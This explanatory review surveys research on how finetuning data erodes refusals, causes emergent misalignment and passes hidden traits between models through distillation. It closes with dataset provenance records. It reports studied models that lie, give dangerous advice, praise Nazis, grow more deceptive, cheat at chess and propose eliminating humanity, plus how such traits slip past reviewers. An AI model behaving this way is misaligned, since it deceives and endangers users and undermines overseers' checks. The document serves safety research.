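The largest and newest of these studies, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), examined 138 finetuned versions of eight models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. In the main set of seven models with three seeds each, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the math problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. A reviewer could therefore treat general instruction data as riskier than narrow tasks, although this rule would sometimes be wrong.

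Here too, runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point line and others did not. No reviewer could have predicted from the data alone which of those runs would cross it.

### Whether a few bad rows are to blame

The harm may not come from a few unusual rows that a better filter might remove. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by finetuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 rows from Alpaca. Random rows raised the rate of harmful answers from about 6% to 76%. When the rows were chosen because their effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data, the rate still reached 53% with one selection method and 67% with another.

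Filtering the worst rows therefore helps, but much of the damage remains. This fits better with many rows each contributing a little than with a few rows causing the damage. However, Guo and colleagues updated all the model's weights. When they instead used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, harmful answers stayed at 2.4% after training on 100 rows but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

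The finetuned models also seem to still recognize harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal representations. When they applied the probe unchanged to the finetuned models' representations at the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including some that complied with most harmful requests.

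At the point just before the answer began, the representations of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones, and they had moved furthest in the models that refused least. The probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, but the same contrast remained. Cao and colleagues do not claim that this shift causes the loss of refusals, since a probe shows only what information is present.

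Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence. They copied the safe model's final-layer internal state into the finetuned model as it began its answer, which restored about 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. In a separate test, finetuning on 100 ordinary rows had raised the rate of harmful answers, and further finetuning on only 10 safety examples brought it back to 0%.

Qi and colleagues suggested that models might forget their safety training. The newer results suggest instead that models still detect danger but no longer act on it, which would explain why so few examples are needed to repair them. Context confusion seems to need a different remedy, because general safety examples did little to reduce it. Adding refusals to a dataset may therefore fix the first problem but not context confusion.

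### When parts of a dataset interact

Effects from different parts of a dataset do not always add. Write E(A) for the change in a behavior after training on dataset A, E(B) for the change after training on B, and E(A + B) for the change after training on both. The interaction is

E(A + B) − E(A) − E(B).

In the calculation with 1,000 rows, the interaction is zero on average because every row contributes the same amount regardless of the other rows. In a real dataset, the interaction can be positive or negative.

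Murray and colleagues found signs of this in Tülu 3. The 250 questions about false inventions belong to a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge its users. When the team left out the rest of that set and varied only the invention questions, the model rejected fewer true claims. The other prompts had apparently made the model more willing to contradict people in general, even though those prompts did not use the same question form.

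*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding harmless data can sometimes strengthen an unwanted effect instead of diluting it. A developer who combines two approved datasets should therefore test a model trained on the combination, even if models trained on each separately behaved well.

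## How do small flaws in one subject spread to others?

Context confusion mostly affects answers about subjects that resemble the training data. But in emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on flawed answers about one subject, such as code, starts giving harmful answers about others, such as money, politics or people. The flaws can be so small and technical that a moderation classifier is unlikely to flag them.

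### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each response contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not told about. In one example, the code is supposed to accept only web addresses belonging to the user's company, but it also accepts lookalikes.

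The team then asked the finetuned model about other things, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Nothing like this appeared in the training data.

A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. On eight questions that the team picked afterward for showing interesting behavior, 20% of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect was, because the 48 questions weren't chosen for their results.

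### The same response after a different prompt

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code in response to similar requests. The other contained the same insecure code as the original dataset, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The responses in the second control were identical to the harmful ones, so the difference in results must have come from the prompts. Betley and colleagues suggest that an assistant who writes vulnerable code for a teacher needs no bad intentions, while one who gives it to an unsuspecting user seems malicious. Training can pick up this difference because the loss depends on the probability of the response given its prompt, so the same response can change the weights differently when the prompt changes.

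A reviewer who read only the responses would reach the same verdict on both datasets, so reviewers have to read each response with its prompt and ask what kind of assistant would answer that request that way.

A good reason in the prompt may not remove the risk completely. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, the teaching context seems to have confined the bad behavior to similar contexts without preventing it.

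### How much bad advice it takes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether the flaw has to be in code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail and were harder to recognize as wrong.

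The team finetuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers. It then asked the models 44 of the original study's questions and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on wrong ones caused it in every subject. In the four subjects compared, the misalignment rate was 56–62% after training on obvious errors and 60–71% after training on subtle ones.

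The errors that reviewers are most likely to miss did slightly more damage than obvious ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Models trained on obvious errors gave absurd answers more often, and the grader counted those answers as incoherent, not misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. For health, 5.8% of the model's answers were misaligned when a quarter of the training answers were subtly wrong, and 61.5% when all of them were. Code needed a larger share of bad examples. The rate was 0.7% when three-quarters of the examples were insecure code, and 17.7% when all of them were. The team warns that these shares are not safe limits, since other researchers have changed models' behavior with much less bad data.

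A clean test result can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the questions' format resembled the coding data.

### Mistakes that people make

Most of the wrong answers in these experiments came from models that researchers had told to answer incorrectly. Real datasets contain accidental mistakes, and the evidence that these cause emergent misalignment is weaker.

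Wang and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written data, including vulnerable code from public projects and poor answers to math questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave many garbled ones. Among models that stayed coherent, the misalignment rate was below 1%. Flawed human data was only slightly worse than good human data, and the difference was inconsistent.

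Training on the human answers caused less incoherence and less misalignment when GPT-4o had lightly rewritten some of them. The unfamiliar style of the human answers may therefore have mattered more than their errors. This fits the finding by Fraser and colleagues that training a model on its own answers does less damage.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Finetuning on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Ordinary human data can therefore have this effect in some models, but errors cannot easily explain all of the effect, since the highest-rated answers also caused it.

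### A feature that predicts the effect

To find out what changes inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. Many of these respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as sarcasm. The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after finetuning on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them to see which ones changed the model's behavior.

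The researchers named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It rose even when only 5% of the training answers were wrong and the model's answers to the test questions showed no misalignment. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could use it as an early warning, although the study does not show that it would reliably catch other kinds of misalignment.

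Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers during pretraining, including malicious ones. Malicious speakers are more likely to give bad advice, so finetuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to imitate them. The model then imitates them in answers on other subjects too.

Individually harmless facts can shift a model's character in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1 in which the finetuning data included 90 answers about personal details, such as a favorite composer. Together the details matched the biography of a notorious dictator. In some contexts, the finetuned model identified itself as him and became broadly misaligned. A fact-checker looking for errors or harmful content would find nothing to remove, because only the combination identifies the person.

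The effect of bad training data can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and finetuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the rate was 0.1%. Finetuning on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, both far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the problem.

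The repair may be incomplete, though. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues also found traces of misalignment after 10,000 benign examples, but only when the questions resembled the original training data, and then at a rate of just 0.41%.

### Why a model learns the broad lesson

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on bad health advice learns to give bad advice across subjects more easily than it learns to give bad advice only about health. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is more stable, has a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary text.

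Nothing in training prevents a model from learning to give bad advice on every subject, because the loss covers only the responses in the dataset. If every prompt is about health, the model's answers about money do not affect the loss. A model that gives bad advice about everything can have the same loss as one that gives bad advice only about health. The second model also has to distinguish health questions from others, which does not lower its loss.

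Zhang and colleagues looked for a training schedule that led to the narrow solution. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. Among schedules under which the model learned the training data equally well, none gave clearly better behavior on other subjects. This supports Soligo and colleagues, but only for one model and one dataset.

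Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a broad solution is always easier. They tested models at intervals during training on insecure code. Those that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before the misalignment was detectable, so stopping early could prevent most of the harm and keep most of the skill. But with reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could learn 90% of the task without it. Perhaps models can more easily learn a task without becoming misaligned when the training subject is further from the test questions.

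In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also found that distance from the training data matters. Before finetuning, they measured the distance of 822 questions from real conversations by comparing each question's internal representation with the average representation of the training prompts. They then asked the finetuned models these questions. The more distant a question was, the less harmful the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This figure overstates how predictable single questions are, because the team first averaged the scores of up to 20 questions with similar distances.

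Researchers rewrote datasets without changing their content, turning bad advice into code and insecure code into advice. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%. A reviewer who counts errors but ignores format would therefore miss part of the risk.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. When they instead used prompts to make models act evil, the harm did not fall with distance. This is a fair argument against a complete switch, but a weaker one against the view of Wang and colleagues, since finetuning could strengthen a character without making it equally active everywhere. Both explanations may be partly right.

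### Why headline rates differ

Published misalignment rates range from almost zero to more than 60%, partly because researchers use different models, data and tests. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Finetuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models in a second experiment.

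The gap between 20% and 6% in the original study comes from the choice of questions. Small tests also add random error. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), for example, the model answers each of 72 questions once, so a single answer can change the rate by 1.4 percentage points.

The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for borderline scores, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

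Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.88% misaligned answers after finetuning on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after finetuning on crude toilet-themed content. Both datasets were odd but harmless, so a rate of about 5% may reflect unusual training data rather than harmful errors in it. A researcher cannot tell which without a comparison model trained on similar but correct data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which introduced the EMERGE benchmark. They finetuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets, using the same training settings and two judges throughout. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts.

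EMERGE measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily). It leaves out test questions about the training subject, because a model that has learned bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. It also checks whether the model has become less capable or less coherent.

For each behavior, let r₀ be the rate before finetuning and r₁ the rate after it. The benchmark reports

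Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

If deceptive answers rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, Δ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every scored answer shows the behavior.

| Model | Average Δ over all behaviors | Δ for deception | Δ for sycophancy | Change in capability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
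| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The models differed widely, but size did not explain the differences, whereas it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. None of the eight has more than 70 billion parameters, so very large models could still be at greater risk. Ministral's high score may partly reflect its loss of capability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the finetuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

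The original eight questions gave a fairly good estimate of overall misalignment but did not show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of finetuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behavior. Averaged over the eight models, finetuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Finetuning on one set of misaligned math answers also produced a rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31.

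A developer who uses only those eight questions could therefore approve a model that has become more deceptive. EMERGE makes this less likely, but it relies on judge models, and Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. Since finetuning results can vary with the random seed, small differences in EMERGE's rankings may not reappear in a second run.

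## Why does it matter which model wrote the data?

OpenAI advises developers who want to build a dataset from a larger model's answers to refine a prompt until the model answers well, then keep the answers that meet their criteria. Finetuning a smaller model on those answers is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model.

A model finetuned on another model's answers can pick up that model's faults along with its skills. Some faults, such as flattery, are visible in the answers. But the finetuned model can also acquire a trait when there is no mention of it in the data, which researchers call subliminal learning. A reviewer can't detect such a trait by reading the data, so they also need to know which model wrote the data.

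### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that did not fit a strict format, leaving only numbers and punctuation. They then finetuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining answers and asked it about its favorite animal.

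Student models trained on a teacher model's numbers named its favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favorite, gave those answers 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

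Misalignment passed to students in the same way. In one experiment, the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from a misaligned teacher's output, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave more harmful answers. In another, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with aligned reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* quotes a student that, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

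Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud says that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

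In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some meaningful references to the traits survived the filtering. The best evidence against this is that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not pass the trait to a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers contained a disguised reference to owls, a different model should be able to learn from it too. The result suggests that the signal is specific to the model that wrote the numbers.

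Newer methods can recover some of these traits by means other than reading the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for prompts that reflect the trait hidden in a dataset. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the data.

### Why imitation in one area affects others

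Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

The main idea fits in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. For a given prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each part of the output changes when each weight changes. If the student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs, one step of size η changes its weights by

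Δθ = η · JᵀJd.

Multiplying this change by d, the direction from the student to the teacher, shows whether the student moved toward the teacher:

d · Δθ = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student either moves toward the teacher or, if the trait has no effect on this output, gets no push in that direction.

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a student can acquire a teacher's preference by training only on numbers. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls equals a, and the number it writes equals a + b. Raising a to 1 creates a teacher that prefers owls and writes 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained only to write 1. Training changes its weights equally, because they affect the number equally, so it ends with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives it half of the teacher's preference for owls.

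Now suppose a second model writes b − a instead. Training it to write 1 raises b to 0.5 and lowers a to −0.5, so its preference for owls falls. Training on the same number has the opposite effect because the second model connects numbers and owls differently. In a real model, the starting weights determine these connections.

The theorem covers only one small step, while finetuning usually takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not keep moving the student toward the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. The theorem explains why subliminal learning is possible, but only experiments can show how strong the effect is.

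### How much the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that traits mostly failed to pass between different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Customers would not normally know this, since model names do not reliably show which models share weights.

A more recent experiment had the same result with a skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and collected its answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student trained on those answers counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so the model could learn it.

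However, a preference can also transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of experiments with small models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. In the Pythia family, this happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, and in 19% when the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders. The median increase in those runs was also much smaller, at 0.8 percentage points instead of 35.3.

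The difference between same-model and cross-model transfer was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain more information than the text alone. With this training, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this signal was easier to explain, though, because the probabilities included those for animal names. In one cross-model test, almost none of the effect remained after the researchers removed these names from the training signal.

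Ordinary text may also carry traits between models better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Given these results, a reviewer cannot judge the risk of a dataset from its text alone. The same file of numbers can be harmless for one student model and change the behavior of another. The reviewer also needs a provenance record of which model wrote the data, whether that model shares a base model with the student, and what instructions or finetuning it had at the time.

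### What carries the trait

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed an early explanation for subliminal learning, that some words and numbers are linked inside a model. Making "owl" more likely, for example, would also make "087" more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues later showed that subliminal learning still occurs without these linked numbers. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. When they excluded these positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

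A single row can contain only a small part of the signal. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in the Pythia models but only 5–36% in four OLMo models, and little of it survived in similar tests on larger models. A teacher that writes some numbers slightly too often can therefore influence a student even though each list looks random, but frequencies don't explain the whole effect.

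*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the student turns such patterns into a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. An instruction to love cats similarly shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student can imitate these changes by learning the same shift, which also makes it prefer cats.

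The team tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding shift in the trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the four animals whose vectors failed to change the original model's preferences also failed to transfer. The account helps explain why transfer between different models is weak, since they represent the same concept differently.

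This explanation fits more complex traits less well. In the letter-counting experiment, a Qwen student that shared its teacher's base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% under the best training setup. The best single steering vector, which Dubiński and colleagues optimized directly for the task, reached only 48.8%. For counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, and the steered model was never right.

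The same study found that a tendency to cheat can also transfer. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students. Cheating is closer than a favorite animal to the misbehavior that developers worry about, although the researchers had deliberately steered the teacher to cheat.

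### When the teacher writes nothing

In some kinds of distillation, the model that influences the student does not write the text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) finetuned teachers to give bad answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice, then used them to train students on harmless prompts in three ways. In the first, the student learned from the teacher's written answers. In the second, it also learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the third, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them.

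The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

| Training method | General prompts | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's answers and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Student's answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

For the first two methods, the team used another model to filter misaligned text out of the teachers' answers to the general prompts. Some subtly bad advice may have passed this filter, so part of the effect may come from flaws that a reviewer could in principle have seen. Math solutions are less likely to contain such advice. With them the effect was smaller, even though the math set was more than six times as large, but it did not disappear.

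Askin and colleagues conclude that the data controls how much misalignment the student acquires, while the teacher determines where it appears. In one test with Qwen3-14B, they paired each of two teachers with answers written by itself or by the other. Students supervised by the teacher with bad medical tutoring gave 52.8% misaligned answers when that teacher had also written the data, and 51.7% when the other had. With the other teacher, which was misaligned on summaries of sports texts, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%.

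With on-policy distillation, a record of data origin could correctly list the student as the author of every answer and still omit the model responsible for the misalignment. Removing misaligned answers during on-policy training did not make the students any less misaligned.

The effect can also be beneficial. With an aligned teacher, all three methods returned misaligned students almost to the original model's level.

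### How likely this is in real training

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA has a setting called rank that controls how many added weights it trains. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect on preferences when they trained all the weights of three models.

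Other results suggest that the effect is not limited to LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that the effect grew with rank in a setup with pairs of better and worse answers. The ranks at which it appears seem to depend on the other training settings, so a developer cannot rely on one choice of rank for protection. Customers of a finetuning service may not know which method the provider uses.

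The fragility also makes the effect easier to miss in testing. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in 12.9% when the test had none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A safety test that uses different instructions from the training could therefore find almost nothing, even if the trait appears in normal use.

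For a customer who follows OpenAI's recipe, the risk of a hidden trait is probably low, because a large model and a smaller one cannot have the same starting weights, and most customers use text, not full probabilities. The risk is higher for an AI developer that finetunes several versions of one base model on each other's outputs, or uses one version to score another. Askin and colleagues cite an earlier study of production training in which removing examples of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) did not prevent later misalignment. Still, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave the teacher model a strong trait, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much the effect matters in production. Real datasets are larger and more varied, which could make the effect weaker or stronger.

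A teacher that shares the student's base is dangerous only if someone has modified it. In the theorem, an unmodified copy of the student corresponds to d = 0, so it has no new trait to pass on. The model's name alone may not show whether it has been modified.

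## What can a record of a dataset's origin show?

Subliminal learning is one reason to record which model wrote a dataset. A provenance record can prove that the data has not changed since someone signed it. It can also identify where the data came from, but that information is only as reliable as the person who supplied it. People often confuse these two functions with each other and with showing that the data is safe to train on, which no record can do.

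### One dataset and its record

Suppose a software company wants to finetune a support assistant on 10,000 rows. It takes 5,000 from its own support logs and 3,000 from a public collection of questions and answers. A larger model writes the other 2,000, on subjects that the logs do not cover. A useful record would describe each part separately:

| | Support logs | Public collection | Model-written answers |
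|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Help-desk system, March 2025 to June 2026 | Hosting site, download of July 3, 2026 | Hosted model, July 2026 |
| Author of the responses | 41 employees | Volunteers, according to the collection's web page | Model name, exact version and any finetuning |
| Prompts | Customers' messages | Questions as published | All 2,000 questions and the standing instructions |
| Filters | Only chats with four or five stars from the customer | Only answers under 500 words | Moderation classifier, with its version and cutoff |
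| Edits | Placeholders for names and order numbers | None | 310 answers, shortened by an editor |
| License or permission | Customer terms that allow training | Share-alike license, with a saved copy | The model provider's terms of use |
| Proof of integrity | Hash and signature | Hash and signature | Hash and signature |

The finished assistant might agree with customers even when they are wrong. No single row would look bad, but the record would suggest a cause. The company kept only highly rated chats, and customers may give higher ratings to employees who agree with them. A reviewer who saw only the remaining 5,000 rows would not know that a filter had removed the others.

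If the larger model's developer reported a fault in one version, the company could also use the record to find every row that version generated. The record should include the standing instructions because, like the instruction to love owls, they may not appear in the rows.

Employees may have pasted chatbot answers into their replies, so the entry "41 employees" could be wrong even if nobody lied. The company's only evidence about who wrote the public rows is a web page. The company knows the name of the hosted model, but probably not which other models share its starting weights.

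### Proof that the data has not changed

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called its hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. The company can therefore compute H(D), the hash of its dataset D, and compute it again just before training to check that the data hasn't changed.

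Someone who can alter the file may also be able to alter the stored hash, so the record needs a digital signature as well. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can have:

signature = Sign(private key, H(D))

Verify(public key, H(D), signature) = yes or no

The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact hash.

Datasets also change for good reasons, and the company can chain the entries that describe those changes. Let rₖ be the description of change number k, including the hash of the new file. The entry's own hash is

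eₖ = H(eₖ₋₁, rₖ),

which depends on every entry before it. If someone quietly rewrites an early entry, all the later hashes change, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest one can notice.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed log that users can add to but not delete from. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision. The advice on signatures explicitly covers finetuning data, and the agencies prefer signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the database. The guidance is voluntary. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a further information sheet that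 treats training data as one part of the AI supply chain, alongside models, software and hardware.

Hashes are especially useful for public data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the curator has checked it. The agencies advise curators to publish a hash for each item and users to discard any item that no longer matches.

A hash can also tie an approval to one exact file. If a reviewer approves the 10,000 rows and a colleague then adds 200 more, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. This rule is sensible because the new rows can interact with the ones already approved.

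A hash protects the data only from changes made after the hash is computed. If flawed rows were already in the file, the hash helps preserve them. It also identifies the file that someone approved, but it doesn't show that the training run used that file. Showing that requires evidence from the training system, such as an outside assessment of the run.

### Statements about where the data came from

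Everything else in the table is a statement by a person. The practice of collecting such statements in a standard form goes back to Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet (*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, 2024). Their questions cover motivation, composition, collection, processing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

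*A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints many of the questions. One is whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set. The software company would have to answer yes, because it left out the chats with low ratings, and that answer might prompt someone to ask how the selection affects the model. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the questions before collecting any data, when the plan is still easy to change.

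Another question is who collected the data, with students, crowdworkers and contractors given as examples. These are all people, so a record for finetuning data needs extra entries for models and their instructions. The form may need less change for security, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards for Better Security* (2025) argues that a few additional questions would be enough.

Gebru and colleagues did not intend the questions as a checklist, and they warn that datasheets are useful only if creators are open about their data. Many creators leave out the parts that a safety reviewer needs most. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that descriptions of public datasets were most complete on how to use the data and least complete on how the creators collected and processed it. They often contained nothing about those steps.

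The largest check on statements about finetuning data comes from Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They audited 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used finetuning collections. For each one, they gathered the license information on the main hosting sites and in the original paper, then looked for a license that the authors had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They compared their results with what three sites listed:

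| Site | No license listed | Same category as in the audit | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

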